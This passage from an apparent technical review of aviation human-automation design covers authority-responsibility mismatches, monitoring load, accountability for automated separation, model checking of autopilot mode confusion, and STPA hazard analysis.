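|---|---|---|
| Vertical profile control | Start the descent | 2 |
| Aircraft configuration | Set the flaps, lower the landing gear | 2 |
| Lateral control | Steer towards the waypoint | 2 |
| Speed control | Enter the commanded speed | 3 |
| Lateral profile management | Choose the next waypoint | 4 |
| Vertical profile management | Clear the aircraft to descend | 5 |
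| Speed management | Work out the speed that keeps the interval | 5 |
| Unusual situations | Decide the landing order, command a longer path | 5 |

Allocation 1 gives the controller every block, even the landing gear, and allocation 5 gives the crews every block. The researchers applied the five allocations to authority and, separately, to responsibility, which gives 25 pairings. In five, authority and responsibility match throughout. In ten, the controller answers for something the crews do, and in the other ten, the crews answer for something the controller does. Bhattacharyya ran every pairing in both versions of the arrival. Two more runs used a deliberately incoherent allocation, which splits closely related actions between air and ground and makes each side answer for what the other does.

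### How the model creates monitoring

The program generates the model's monitoring tasks automatically, without a prewritten list. Each time it passes an action to the agent with authority, it checks which agent is responsible. If a different agent is responsible, the program gives that agent a monitoring action, due immediately afterwards. That agent has both authority and responsibility for the check, so the check doesn't create another monitoring action. The program also logs an information transfer whenever one agent's action needs a value that another agent's action has set.

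Every action counts as one unit of load, and so does every check. If action i happens nᵢ times during the arrival, the rule amounts to this:

load on an agent = Σ nᵢ, over every action i for which the agent has authority, responsibility or both

The arrival requires the same number of actions however the designer divides them, but each action that one agent performs and another answers for adds a check. If the crews do everything and the controller answers for everything, every action needs a check and the total doubles.

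Later in the thesis, Bhattacharyya caps the ground's own actions at 850, midway between doing all the work and doing half of it, which implies about 1,130 actions for the whole arrival. In the extreme case, the controller would have to make that many checks in roughly 800 seconds, or more than one a second. These totals depend heavily on what counts as an action, so they are less reliable than the doubling. *Computational Assessment of Different Air-Ground Function Allocations* (IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) varied authority alone and left out three calculations that the program repeats very often. It counted only about ten actions for the controller in the allocations that gave the crews most of the work.

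The counting rule used by Ijtsma and colleagues treats authority and responsibility alike, so it doesn't support their conclusion that an agent's total load depends more on how designers allocate responsibility than on how they allocate authority. Under the rule, a controller who performs every task but is responsible for none has the same load as one who is responsible for all the tasks while other agents perform them. But the two controllers do different kinds of work, which matters a good deal when the agent is a person.

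### Information and timing

In the model, agents transfer information for two reasons. The first is that they divide the work. An agent that does all the work needs no information from others, so these transfers are highest when air and ground share the work about equally. The second is monitoring, which can require considerably more transfers than the work itself. For example, a crew that does none of the work but is responsible for all of it must get every value it checks from the controller, because it set none of them itself.

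The incoherent allocation also sharply increased transfers. For example, one agent would calculate the distance to a waypoint, and another would immediately need it to set the course. In the study of authority alone, a similar split gave the controller roughly three times as many transfers as the next-highest allocation. Everyone's task load still looked reasonable, so an analyst who checked only task load would have accepted that design.

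Totals also don't show when the work occurs. In one pairing, the crews enter their own speeds but the controller is responsible for those speeds. The controller had three bursts of heavy monitoring, starting about 100, 180 and 480 seconds into the run, and was busiest overall between 350 and 480 seconds. In another pairing, the controller sets the speeds and waypoints and the crews are responsible for both. When the western aircraft had priority, the two crews behind it did most of their monitoring while slowing down to keep their intervals, which is also when crews have to set flaps.

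Bhattacharyya then fixed who was responsible for each action and let an optimisation program choose who performed it. When the program had to minimise information transfer, it tended to give authority for an action to the side responsible for it. With one side responsible for everything and no limit on load, that side did everything and no information was transferred. When the program had to maximise transfer, as a designer might want for cross-checking, it gave all the work to the side that was not responsible. Across the 30 solutions for each aim, the average transfer was nearly three times as high when the program maximised it.

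Neither extreme is a sensible design, because one has no independent check and the other doubles the work to check everything. Adding limits on load produced compromises, some of them strange. In one solution, the ground calculated the distance to the runway for two of the aircraft and the third aircraft calculated its own, because this balanced the count. A real controller would have to remember which aircraft was the exception, and the model doesn't account for that effort.

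### What the model assumes about the monitor

In the model, the responsible agent checks every action immediately and never makes a mistake. Bhattacharyya defines the minimum check as looking at one indicator of whether the result is good, and the maximum as handling all the information that the acting agent handled.

The study assumes perfect agents because if even a perfect agent would be overloaded, the fault lies in the allocation, and better training will not fix it. But the acting agents are perfect too, so checking their work never catches an error. Because monitoring in this model adds work without any benefit, the study can show where mismatches create work but not which of them are worth having.

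People are poor at sustained monitoring. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Bhattacharyya cites consistent later findings that people are ineffective monitors, and that having too little to do makes them bored and disengaged. Busy monitors may drop monitoring before their other tasks, as Kim's simulated pilots did.

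Bhattacharyya also reviews experiments in which real pilots and controllers shared the job of keeping aircraft apart. The controllers reported more work and worried about safety. They preferred to resolve conflicts earlier than the pilots did, and tended to cancel the delegation when they thought a crew was waiting too long. So a responsible person may deal with a mismatch by taking the task back, which changes the allocation mid-operation and returns the work to someone who was supposed to be free of it.

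The model therefore probably overstates how many checks a person would make, and certainly overstates how good they would be. Its monitoring count is most useful as a list of checks that the design relies on someone to make. The analyst can add these checks to the task table and test them like any other task, but the responsible agent must also have some way to intervene. How long a person needs to take over is a separate question that requires experiments with people.

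### The pilot's position in law

The pilot in command formally has both final authority and responsibility, but a mismatch between the two appears when the pilot hands a task to a machine. At a conference covered by Aerospace America (2026), Pritchett, now at Penn State, pointed out that a pilot can delegate authority to automation, and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. The same is true for the remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft, however much of the flying the automation does.

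Pritchett complains that designers take advantage of this by building automation that acts freely and leaving a person to notice subtle trouble in time and take over, often in situations that person has rarely practised. She traces the warning that people are poor monitors to a 1951 US National Research Council report, which also contains the Fitts list.

She would keep pilots flying and give routine radio calls and system checks to machines. By her figures, a technical malfunction occurs on roughly a fifth of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with it quietly. Accident statistics leave out these successes. She also wants automation to report what it is doing and why, and to ask for help when it is near its limits. The controller's display at Zurich gave no such warning.

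Automation that alerted the pilot when it needed intervention would reduce the monitoring load, since the pilot could respond to alerts instead of checking every action. But it could only flag problems it detected, so the pilot would still have to watch for others.

### Who answers when software keeps aircraft apart

Today's arrangement is tolerable because the pilot can revoke the automation's authority, and some proposed systems would remove that ability. Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) examined one such system for NASA in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*. At present, pilots flying under visual rules watch for other aircraft and avoid them, while controllers separate aircraft flying under instrument rules. Digital Flight would add a third mode, in which software on the aircraft, on the ground or in the cloud keeps aircraft apart, with no pilot or controller as a backup.

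They use "accountability" for the duty to answer for an outcome and "responsibility" for the duty to carry a task through, which they think people can delegate to a machine. Despite the difference in terms, they agree with Pritchett that only people, or organisations made up of people, can answer for what happens.

Lacher and colleagues grade automation by what the human can still do. A pilot can switch off an autopilot. The remote pilot of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, can send it new waypoints or a new heading but cannot move its control surfaces. Most modern jet engines have a digital controller with no manual override, and if the controller fails, the engine fails too. No one expects the pilot to supervise the fuel flow second by second. Lacher and colleagues argue that a person should be accountable at the point where that person could have affected the outcome. Under Digital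 Flight, that point would seldom come during an encounter between two aircraft.

They expect accountability to move to several parties:

- The operator, meaning the organisation that controls whether and how a flight takes place, would answer to the regulator for keeping its aircraft separated.
- Companies that supply traffic, weather and flight-plan data would answer to the operator and probably to the regulator as well, as aircraft repair firms do now.
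- Developers would answer to the regulator through certification, and less formally to the operators who rely on their products.

Aircraft maintenance is their model for how this could work. A pilot must check that a licensed mechanic has signed the logbook, but does not inspect the repair. Similarly, an operator would choose qualified suppliers, configure the software and show that it meets a set standard. The accountable party would do most of its work before the flight.

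Lacher and colleagues also offer a test that fits well with a task list. They say that if two parties seem to share accountability for a function, the analyst has not divided it far enough and should continue until each part has one accountable party. This test would catch gaps like the missing maintenance briefing at Zurich.

The scheme is less convincing about what happens when everyone complies and two aircraft still collide. Lacher and colleagues write that an operator has met its accountability as long as the aircraft's flight control system follows the separation software's guidance. Accountability for the collision would then pass to whoever certified the software or judged its required performance safe enough. They accept this chain of accountability, and note that a controller today is accountable for applying the separation distance while someone else is accountable for the distance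 being adequate. But the chain must end in an established performance standard, and for automated separation NASA has so far only proposed one, in a companion paper.

### Keeping the pilot responsible or moving responsibility

Designers can deal with a mismatch between authority and responsibility in two broad ways. They can leave a person responsible and give that person the means to see what is happening and intervene, or they can move responsibility, along with authority, to the organisation that operates the automation or the company that built it.

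The best argument for keeping a person in command is that an emergency may arise that nobody planned for. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM, Blanks, Cook and colleagues point out that US rules let only the pilot in command, not the operator as an organisation, break the rules in an in-flight emergency. They ask whether an operator could exercise this power in advance by programming responses that the regulator has approved. That might work for foreseen emergencies, but it would turn the pilot's judgement into another procedure, with the same gaps as any list of tasks. They also cite the European regulator's position that automation may take over control but "a human is always in command".

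However, a person in command can do little without information and time. Someone who supervises several aircraft at once has less of both, and the economic case for many new services depends on having one person supervise several aircraft. If the supervisor could not have prevented an accident, holding that person responsible gives investigators someone to question but does not make the flight safer.

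If responsibility does move, it could go to either the operator or the manufacturer. Blanks and colleagues lean towards the operator, which buys, configures and maintains the automation and writes the procedures for using it. An airline already answers for maintenance that it contracts out. But an operator can hardly oversee decisions it does not understand, so they would require some transparency about how the system decides and how changing its settings affects it. The manufacturer would have to define the limits of what it can do. The case for holding the manufacturer accountable is that it wrote the rules by which the software decides. Against that, it does not choose where the aircraft flies or how the operator has set it up. (Lacher and Anna Dietrich contributed to both the white paper and the NASA analysis, so their agreement about operators is not independent support.)

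Moving responsibility to an organisation does not end the mismatch, because the software still acts and people still answer for it, but the monitoring now happens later. Audits and data reviews can find a pattern of bad decisions, but they cannot stop a decision that is about to cause a collision. Only a second automatic system or a person with the means to intervene could do that, so the design has to include one of them to keep the check that the pilot used to provide.

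The United States is close to adopting a version of this for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, under proposed rules called Part 108. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rules would shift responsibility for compliance from individual pilots to the operating organisation. Pilots would no longer need a traditional certificate. The organisation would train its own staff and appoint a supervisor for overall safety and coordinators to monitor individual flights.

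According to the law firm DLA Piper's (2025) summary of their comments, drone operators objected that the proposal effectively rules out direct control by a pilot, because coordinators would give only high-level commands through the automation. This restriction is consistent with making the organisation responsible, but it leaves the coordinator monitoring a flight with limited means to correct it. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, so the final text may differ.

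## Proving that commands cannot conflict or control become unclear

A design that lets one agent step in for another also lets two agents act on the same thing at once. In the descent example, the pilot and the autoflight system are both able and permitted to set the target height. A table can show that overlap, but whether it causes trouble depends on the order of events during a flight, and nobody can check every order by hand.

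In model checking, the analyst describes the design as a state machine, which is a set of states and the events that move the design from one to another. A program then checks every reachable state, meaning every state that some sequence of events leads to, for one that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, it prints the events that led there.

### The property to check

The property for authority has three parts, which must hold in every reachable state s, for every resource r and for any two different agents a and b that can act on r. A resource is anything agents can control, such as the aircraft's pitch or target altitude.

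- Exclusivity: not (exclusive(a, r, s) and exclusive(b, r, s))
- Priority: if a and b command incompatible actions on r, then either a outranks b or b outranks a, but not both
- Agreement: believed_holder(a, r, s) = holder(r, s)

The holder of control can be "nobody". *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) mentions an autopilot that has disconnected itself while the crew, who are not flying, think it is still engaged. No two commands conflict in that case, but the agreement condition fails because the crew are wrong about who has control.

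Agents can issue incompatible commands even when they share a goal. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais give the example of two agents that are both trying to bring an aircraft to 5,000 feet. One has the current altitude as 6,000 feet and the other has it as 4,000, so the first commands a descent and the second a climb.

The analyst also has to choose the resources carefully. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 pushed the control column forward to continue their approach while the autopilot, in its go-around mode, moved the tailplane to raise the nose. The aircraft later pitched up steeply and stalled, and 264 people died. If an analyst listed the elevators and the tailplane as separate resources, each would have one agent commanding it and the check would pass, because the conflict appears only when pitch is treated as the resource.

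### A climb that did not stop

A small autopilot example from a NASA study by Everett Palmer shows how the search works. In the study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, modeled one incident from the study as a state machine.

The autopilot's pitch mode determines whether the aircraft climbs at a set vertical speed, climbs at whatever rate keeps a set airspeed, or holds its present altitude. Separately, the pilot can arm altitude capture, which stops the climb at a target altitude. Without it, the aircraft keeps climbing. When the aircraft gets close to the target, the autopilot switches to a fourth pitch mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly, and disarms capture at the same moment.

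In the simulator, a controller cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the target altitude, which armed altitude capture, and chose a vertical speed. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot began levelling off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode with capture disarmed. The display had changed when the autopilot began levelling off, but a tenth of a second was too short for anyone to read it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft climbed through its target. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

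Rushby's model has three variables: the pitch mode, whether capture is armed, and whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target.

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Pitch mode changes to the one selected | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms, or disarms if already armed | Switches on or off to match |
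| Aircraft nears the target | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes levelling off and capture disarms | None |
| Aircraft reaches the target | If levelling off or armed, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture disarms | Switches off |

The pilot in this model thinks of capture as one thing that stays on until the aircraft arrives. That is a reasonable simplification, and the levelling-off mode would be a mere detail if the simplification always gave the right answer. It does so as long as this stays true:

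pilot expects a level-off = (capture armed or pitch mode is levelling off)

This is the agreement condition applied to one job. The pilot should believe that the autopilot will stop the climb exactly when it will. Rushby gave the model to Murφ, a search program from Stanford University, which found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time:

| Step | Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a level-off |
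|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| 1 | Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Aircraft nears the target | Levelling off | No | Yes |
| 3 | Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The two sides still agree at step 2, because the autopilot is levelling off, and disagree at step 3. Rushby did not know how closely the model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, but the same sequence surprised the captain.

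### Repairs that create new surprises

Palmer and the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson had already examined this autopilot by hand and suggested leaving capture armed until the aircraft is holding its target altitude. When Rushby added this repair to the model, the search found a new fault. If the pilot selected altitude hold partway through the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture, while the pilot still expected it to work once the climb resumed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might cause problems elsewhere in the design, but had not reported this one.

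Rushby corrected that error and reran the search, which found that a second press of the capture button during the level-off disarmed capture without stopping the level-off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button in the levelling-off mode, and the next search found no errors. It covered seven states: three ordinary pitch modes, each with capture armed or not, and the levelling-off mode with capture armed.

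The proof for the last repair assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing, because in the model a press that the autopilot ignores also leaves the pilot's expectation unchanged. A pilot who pressed it to cancel the level-off, and thought it had worked, would be as surprised as the captain in Palmer's study. Rushby presents the repair as a simple choice and says the best choice is not obvious.

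To represent a forgetful pilot in the same model, Rushby added an event that randomly flips the pilot's expectation, and the search immediately found many violations. Rushby then added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, had the pilot look at it before every action, and required agreement only right after the pilot's actions. The violations disappeared. This is an easy way to find out whether a display would help, though the result depends on the pilot looking every time.

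### Whether the display tells the user enough

This method takes a model of the machine's modes and a model of what the user understands. It produces either a sequence of events that makes the two diverge or a statement that no such sequence exists. Analysts can't observe a pilot's mental model directly, but a plausible one based on training materials is enough because Rushby's aim is to find error-prone designs. Analysts can also run the mental model of a pilot trained on one aircraft type alongside another type's autopilot to see what conversion training should stress.

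Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann worked on the same comparison at about the same time, concentrating on the display. They asked whether the interface and the manual together give users enough information to predict what the machine will do after each action. If the same action can have two different outcomes when the display is the same, training cannot solve the problem, because even a perfect user cannot tell which outcome will follow. Rushby cites their finding of such a fault in an autopilot then in service.

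### Adding procedures and slips

In Rushby's model, the pilot can press any button at any time, whereas real pilots mostly follow procedures and make recognisable kinds of errors. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass start from a task model, which breaks a job into activities and single actions and gives conditions for when each activity should start, repeat and finish. Their software translates the task model for the model checker and combines it with models of the device and its surroundings.

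The software can also add slips, in which the person stops attending to one of the conditions and so skips an activity, repeats it or does it at the wrong time. The analyst sets the maximum number of slips. If the search finds a hazard, the output shows what the person was trying to do at each step, which a list of button presses would not.

Bolton and Bass demonstrated their method on a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief. A practitioner enters the dose, the minimum delay between doses and an hourly limit. With no slips by the practitioner, the search covered about 4 million states and found that treatment never started with a wrong value. With one slip allowed, the search found a hazard in 70 seconds. The practitioner skips setting the delay and presses enter, and treatment starts with a delay nobody prescribed. Bolton and Bass then changed the design so that the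 pump would not start until the practitioner had reviewed the prescription. The new design passed with one slip and failed with two, although they considered one of the slips in the failing sequence somewhat unrealistic.

*Using Model Checking to Explore Checklist-Guided Pilot Behavior* (Bolton and Bass, 2012) applies task models to landing an airliner. Spoilers are plates on the wings that reduce lift and slow the aircraft. Pilots arm them during the approach so that they deploy automatically on touchdown, but arming them before the landing gear doors have fully opened can make them deploy in the air. The checklist puts the landing gear immediately before the spoilers, and pilots confirm the gear is down by checking for three green lights. Those lights come on once the wheels are down, before the doors finish opening.

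A pilot who follows the list promptly can therefore arm the spoilers too early, while one who waits for the doors may go on to the flaps and forget to arm the spoilers at all. In the model, the doors take ten seconds to open and the whole approach to the glide path takes 18 seconds, which leaves little time to wait. Bolton and Bass varied the pilot's behaviour and the timing of the doors, found problems with both, and used the model to compare changes to the aircraft, the display and the procedure. The fault is a misleading cue about whether the automation is ready, and it arises even though the pilot and the automation never issue contrary orders.

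### Authority as a claim on a resource

Research groups in Toulouse use Petri nets to model authority directly. A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions. A token in a place shows that something is currently true, such as that the autopilot is climbing. A transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token, and firing moves the tokens to the places that follow it.

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) defines three strengths of authority over a resource. An agent with access can use the resource when it is free. An agent with pre-emption can take it from another agent at any time. An agent with a control guarantee cannot lose the resource to the other agent while using it. Each gain by one agent is a loss for the other, so the analyst has to describe authority for each pair of agents.

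Two agents that both have only access to a resource each wait for the other to finish, whereas two that both have pre-emption can take it from each other indefinitely. Tessier and Dehais count every pairing except mutual access as a potential conflict, which would include every aircraft whose pilot can switch off the autopilot. The classification is therefore useful as a list of places to look, but the analyst still needs the priority and agreement conditions to decide which pairings are faults.

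This framework takes as input the agents' possible actions and their rights to take resources from each other. It outputs a forbidden arrangement of tokens, such as two users of something only one can use, or a transition that can never fire again. *What the heck is it doing?* reproduces the MD-88 surprise this way without assuming anything about the pilot's thoughts. The transition to altitude hold requires that capture be armed or that the autopilot be levelling off. After the captain's last action, neither is true, so the transition cannot fire when the aircraft reaches its target.

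The second case in that paper was unplanned. In July 2011, the French research agency ONERA was flying Ressac, an unmanned helicopter, towards the first of three waypoints when it began to rain. A safety pilot took over with a switch that cut off the automation and, while trying to land, happened to fly over the first waypoint. The software had no information about the switch, so it registered the waypoint and moved on to the next phase of its plan. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed control back, the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. The team expected it to head for the first, and none of them understood what it was doing.

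Ressac had a clear priority rule that the safety pilot could always take over, but it did not help because neither side had registered what the other had done in the meantime. Pizziol and colleagues trace both cases to a hidden transition, in which one agent's state changes without the other registering it. Designers can remove the agent's authority to make the change alone, or have it inform the other agent. Pizziol and colleagues add that a human agent may not notice the message.

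### What happened when people met the predicted conflicts

Mercier and colleagues first tested how people react to such a conflict on the ground. Fourteen people steered a robot by remote control while trying to identify a target. The researchers then simulated a failing battery, which made the robot start driving back to base. The screen showed the change in three places, but ten people kept trying to identify the target, nine of them for the full 50 seconds. In a second experiment with 12 other people, the robot's software blanked the camera view for four seconds and showed a message about the battery instead. Ten let go at once. The other two understood the message but thought there was time left. The experiment doesn't show whether the message or the loss of the picture they were concentrating on made the difference.

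Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, applied the method in a flight simulator. They designed an autopilot with features taken from real ones and modelled it as a Petri net, with one token for the autopilot's state and another for what the pilot could know. The net had three hidden transitions that were certain to leave another transition dead. Ten general aviation pilots then flew a scenario containing all three.

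| Hidden change | Pilots who met it | Noticed it | Corrected it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot has told the autopilot to level off, but it climbs because the aircraft is within 5 knots of its maximum speed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| A brief overspeed disconnects the autopilot, and the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| The pilot has told the autopilot to descend, but it levels off because the aircraft is near its maximum speed | 9 | 8 | 1 |

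(The paper's abstract says that eight pilots missed the first change. Its results list seven who missed it and one who noticed but still climbed too far.)

The pilots performed this poorly even though the researchers had told them what the experiment was about and trained them on exactly these behaviours. Shortly beforehand, each pilot had correctly explained the autopilot's logic and recovered from all three situations. In the second situation, half the pilots took 18 seconds or more to make a useful move, although they only had to press the autopilot button. In the third, only one pilot later said he had understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed.

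The net classified the three transitions as the same kind of fault, but the pilots clearly did not find them equally hard. The first came just after take-off, when they were busy entering instructions. The second came as they watched the altimeter approach a target. A formal search can find such faults but can't rank them, so Pizziol and colleagues recommend experiments to do that. Their own experiment included no mode changes that the net had classified as harmless, so it doesn't show how well the net separates dangerous changes from safe ones.

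The researchers object that Rushby's method relies on assumptions about the pilot's mental model, but their net needs assumptions too. In the first situation, the display did show the climb, with the vertical speed in red. The researchers classed the change as hidden because they judged that pilots would miss it. Most pilots did miss it, so the judgement was good, but the researchers did not derive it from the net.

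### Priority rules in aircraft

Designers usually prevent conflicting commands by deciding in advance whose command will take effect. The common rules for deciding this vary in how well they satisfy the priority condition, and they do less to ensure agreement.

| Rule | Whose command counts | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnect | The pilot's | Whether the pilot knows what the autopilot has been doing |
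| Sidestick priority button | That of the pilot who pressed it last | Which pilot ought to have control |
| Flight-envelope limits | The computer's, beyond a set limit | Whether the computer's data are right |
| Automatic disconnection outside the envelope | The pilot's | Whether the pilot notices in time |
| Resolution advisory over controller | The advisory's, unless following it would endanger the aircraft | Whether the controller knows about it |

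Sidestick priority is the weakest of these rules. On Airbus fly-by-wire airliners, the two pilots' sticks do not move together. If both pilots use them at once, the computers add the two inputs, up to the limit of one full deflection, and an automated voice calls "dual input". If one pilot pulls fully back and the other pushes fully forward, the inputs cancel and the aircraft follows neither. That breaks the priority condition until one pilot presses the button that cuts out the other stick. The other pilot can then press their own button to take priority back, so both pilots have what Mercier and colleagues call pre-emption.

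This happened on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. According to the French investigators, one copilot took priority during the stall and the other took it back almost at once without saying so. The electronics followed their rule correctly. A model that included each pilot's belief about who was flying would have failed the agreement condition. (Blending a pilot's commands continuously with an autopilot's raises a similar difficulty throughout the period of shared control.)

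Flight-envelope limits are firmer, because in normal control mode they give the computer something close to a control guarantee. But they depend on sensors, and some failures remove them. On flight 447, inconsistent airspeed readings put the computers into a mode without the usual stall protection. An analyst therefore has to include every such mode in the state machine, with the events that lead to it, because each has a different priority rule.

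In the first situation Pizziol and colleagues describe, a speed protection worked as designed and still caused a conflict. The autopilot climbed to keep the aircraft from going too fast, although an air traffic controller had told the pilot to level off because of traffic 600 feet above. The protection had priority over the pilot's setting, so it was clear which command applied, but the designer had ranked overspeed above altitude without knowing the reason for the altitude instruction. By contrast, automatic disconnection hands control to the pilot just as the aircraft leaves its flight envelope. Pizziol and colleagues think designers can't avoid this, since no control law can fly an aircraft outside its envelope, and must work on the warning instead.

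### How far a proof reaches

The number of states grows very fast. Twenty independent on-off conditions have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion. In Bolton and Bass's benchmarks, the number of states grew only in proportion to the number of slips allowed, but it rose from hundreds to around a million when the task went from one action to four. The pump model had tens of millions of states even though it reduced every value to "correct" or "incorrect". According to Rushby, programs routinely handle tens of millions of states one by one, and often far more with symbolic methods that treat many states together. That capacity is enough for one autopilot's mode logic but barely enough for several people and machines acting at once, although researchers have exhaustively searched a simplified model of the Überlingen collision.

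Analysts keep models small by leaving things out, and some omissions are safer than others. Rushby's model allows an aircraft to reach its target altitude before getting near it. This impossible sequence does not undermine the proof, because a design that passes with extra sequences also passes without them. At worst, the search raises a false alarm. If a model leaves out something that can really happen, however, the search may pass a faulty design. In their review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu accordingly describe the result as a proof about "an appropriately scaled model".

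Human behaviour is the part most likely to be missing from a proof. A proof that assumes the pilot always checks the light doesn't apply to a pilot who is too busy to look, and the proof for the pump held with one slip but not with two. Rushby's method doesn't cover problems of attention or of recalling the wrong mental model, and Pizziol and colleagues don't claim that their net finds every conflict.

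Researchers have automated some of the preparation, which makes analysts less likely to overlook something. Software can derive the properties to check from the task model, and a later method by Bolton, Molinaro and Houser generates errors as departures from the modelled task. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with simulation to find automation surprises early in design. The two methods complement each other because a search like Rushby's covers every order of events but not how long they take, while a simulation includes timing but covers only the runs that someone chooses.

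*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by Honeywell and SRI International, points out that engineers use machine-learned components largely because they can't write the desired behaviour as explicit logic. Without that logic, there is no state machine to search. An analyst can still model the rules around the component, including who can override it and when, and let the component issue any command at any moment. If the three conditions hold in that model, they hold whatever the component has learned. This method can establish whose command counts, but it does not help the pilot predict what the component will do next.

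## Hazard analysis for several controllers acting together

Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) early in a project, when designers may know only that an air traffic controller, a crew and some software will share the work of keeping aircraft apart. Model checking needs a precise design and a stated property, which designers don't yet have at that stage. STPA is a hazard analysis method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT. Analysts use it to list the commands that would be dangerous, the circumstances that would make them so, and the reasons an agent might issue them anyway.

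### The four steps

*A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, applies STPA to a future US airspace that includes air taxis. These small aircraft would carry people on demand, flying low over cities in denser traffic than controllers handle today.

The analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes nobody will accept. Poh lists seven, ranging from death or injury to public opposition to air taxis. The analyst then identifies hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss. Poh lists six, and the most important here is that aircraft do not keep the minimum distance from each other or from objects on the ground. Finally, the analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint that the design must enforce.

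The second step is to draw a diagram of control, in which each agent that gives commands has a box, with arrows down to whatever it commands and arrows back up for feedback. STPA texts call any such agent a controller, whether it is a person, a program or a regulator. Poh's diagram has the regulators at the top, the aircraft and their operators at the bottom, and a single box between them for air traffic management. That box is deliberately vague because the designers have yet to decide who does the work inside it. Every agent has a process model, which is its set of beliefs about the thing it controls. Feedback keeps those beliefs current, and an agent with a false belief can give a dangerous command even if its reasoning is sound.

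In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe in one of four ways:

- The agent does not give the command.
- The agent gives it.
- The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The agent stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Poh examines one broad command, "coordination", which covers anything air traffic management might tell an air taxi. One unsafe control action is failing to coordinate two aircraft that are about to collide. Another is letting an air taxi into airspace that has no room for it.

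The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. For the failure to coordinate, Poh's causal scenarios include these:

- Air traffic management has the information but is busy with other tasks and does not recognise the conflict.
- There are more aircraft than it can track, so the information never reaches it.
- It sends an instruction, but the crew is busy and acts on it too late.

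No component fails in any of these scenarios, and the first fairly describes the situation of the lone controller at Zurich. Each scenario leads to a requirement. For example, Poh uses the second to derive a rule that the system should admit only as many aircraft as it can detect, track and coordinate.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers usually look for hazards with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of the design can fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it, usually until they reach failures whose rates they know. Both methods are good at finding a single part, such as a valve or power supply, on which the whole system depends.

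Leveson argues in *STPA Handbook* that accidents also come from unsafe interactions between parts, even when no part has failed. The standard example is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) describes the probable sequence. The legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The jolt triggered the footpad sensors, which sent the computer a brief signal, as required. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, as specified. The lander then fell and hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour. An FMEA of the sensors would cover missing or false signals, but here the sensors had correctly reported a movement within their design range.

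In the Überlingen collision, the backup telephone system had a fault that a failure analysis could well have caught. TCAS, however, worked as its designers had specified, and an FMEA of the TCAS unit would not naturally include a correct advisory that contradicts the air traffic controller.

A fault tree can also mislead by treating layers of protection as independent when they are not. Suppose the controller fails to separate two aircraft in one dangerous encounter in a thousand, and TCAS fails in one in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-a-million chance that both fail, but this is valid only if neither layer interferes with the other. At Überlingen, the controller's late attempt to separate the aircraft undid the one TCAS was making.

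An analyst can add "controller and TCAS give contrary instructions" to a fault tree, but has to think of it first. Ordinary STPA is only partly better, because the analyst examines one agent's command at a time and has to remember what the other agents might be doing.

### Listing what two agents can do together

*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives analysts a list of command combinations to check, so they don't have to rely on memory. If two agents, c₁ and c₂, control the same process and can each give two commands, u₁ and u₂, the list has 2⁴ = 16 combinations, because each agent either gives or does not give each command. The combinations range from neither agent giving any command to both agents giving both. For each one, the analyst looks for a context in which it would be hazardous.

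A second list deals with timing. Every command has a start, S(u), and an end, E(u). The analyst considers each case in which one agent starts or ends a command before the other agent starts or ends the other command, such as

c₁: E(u₁) before c₂: S(u₂)

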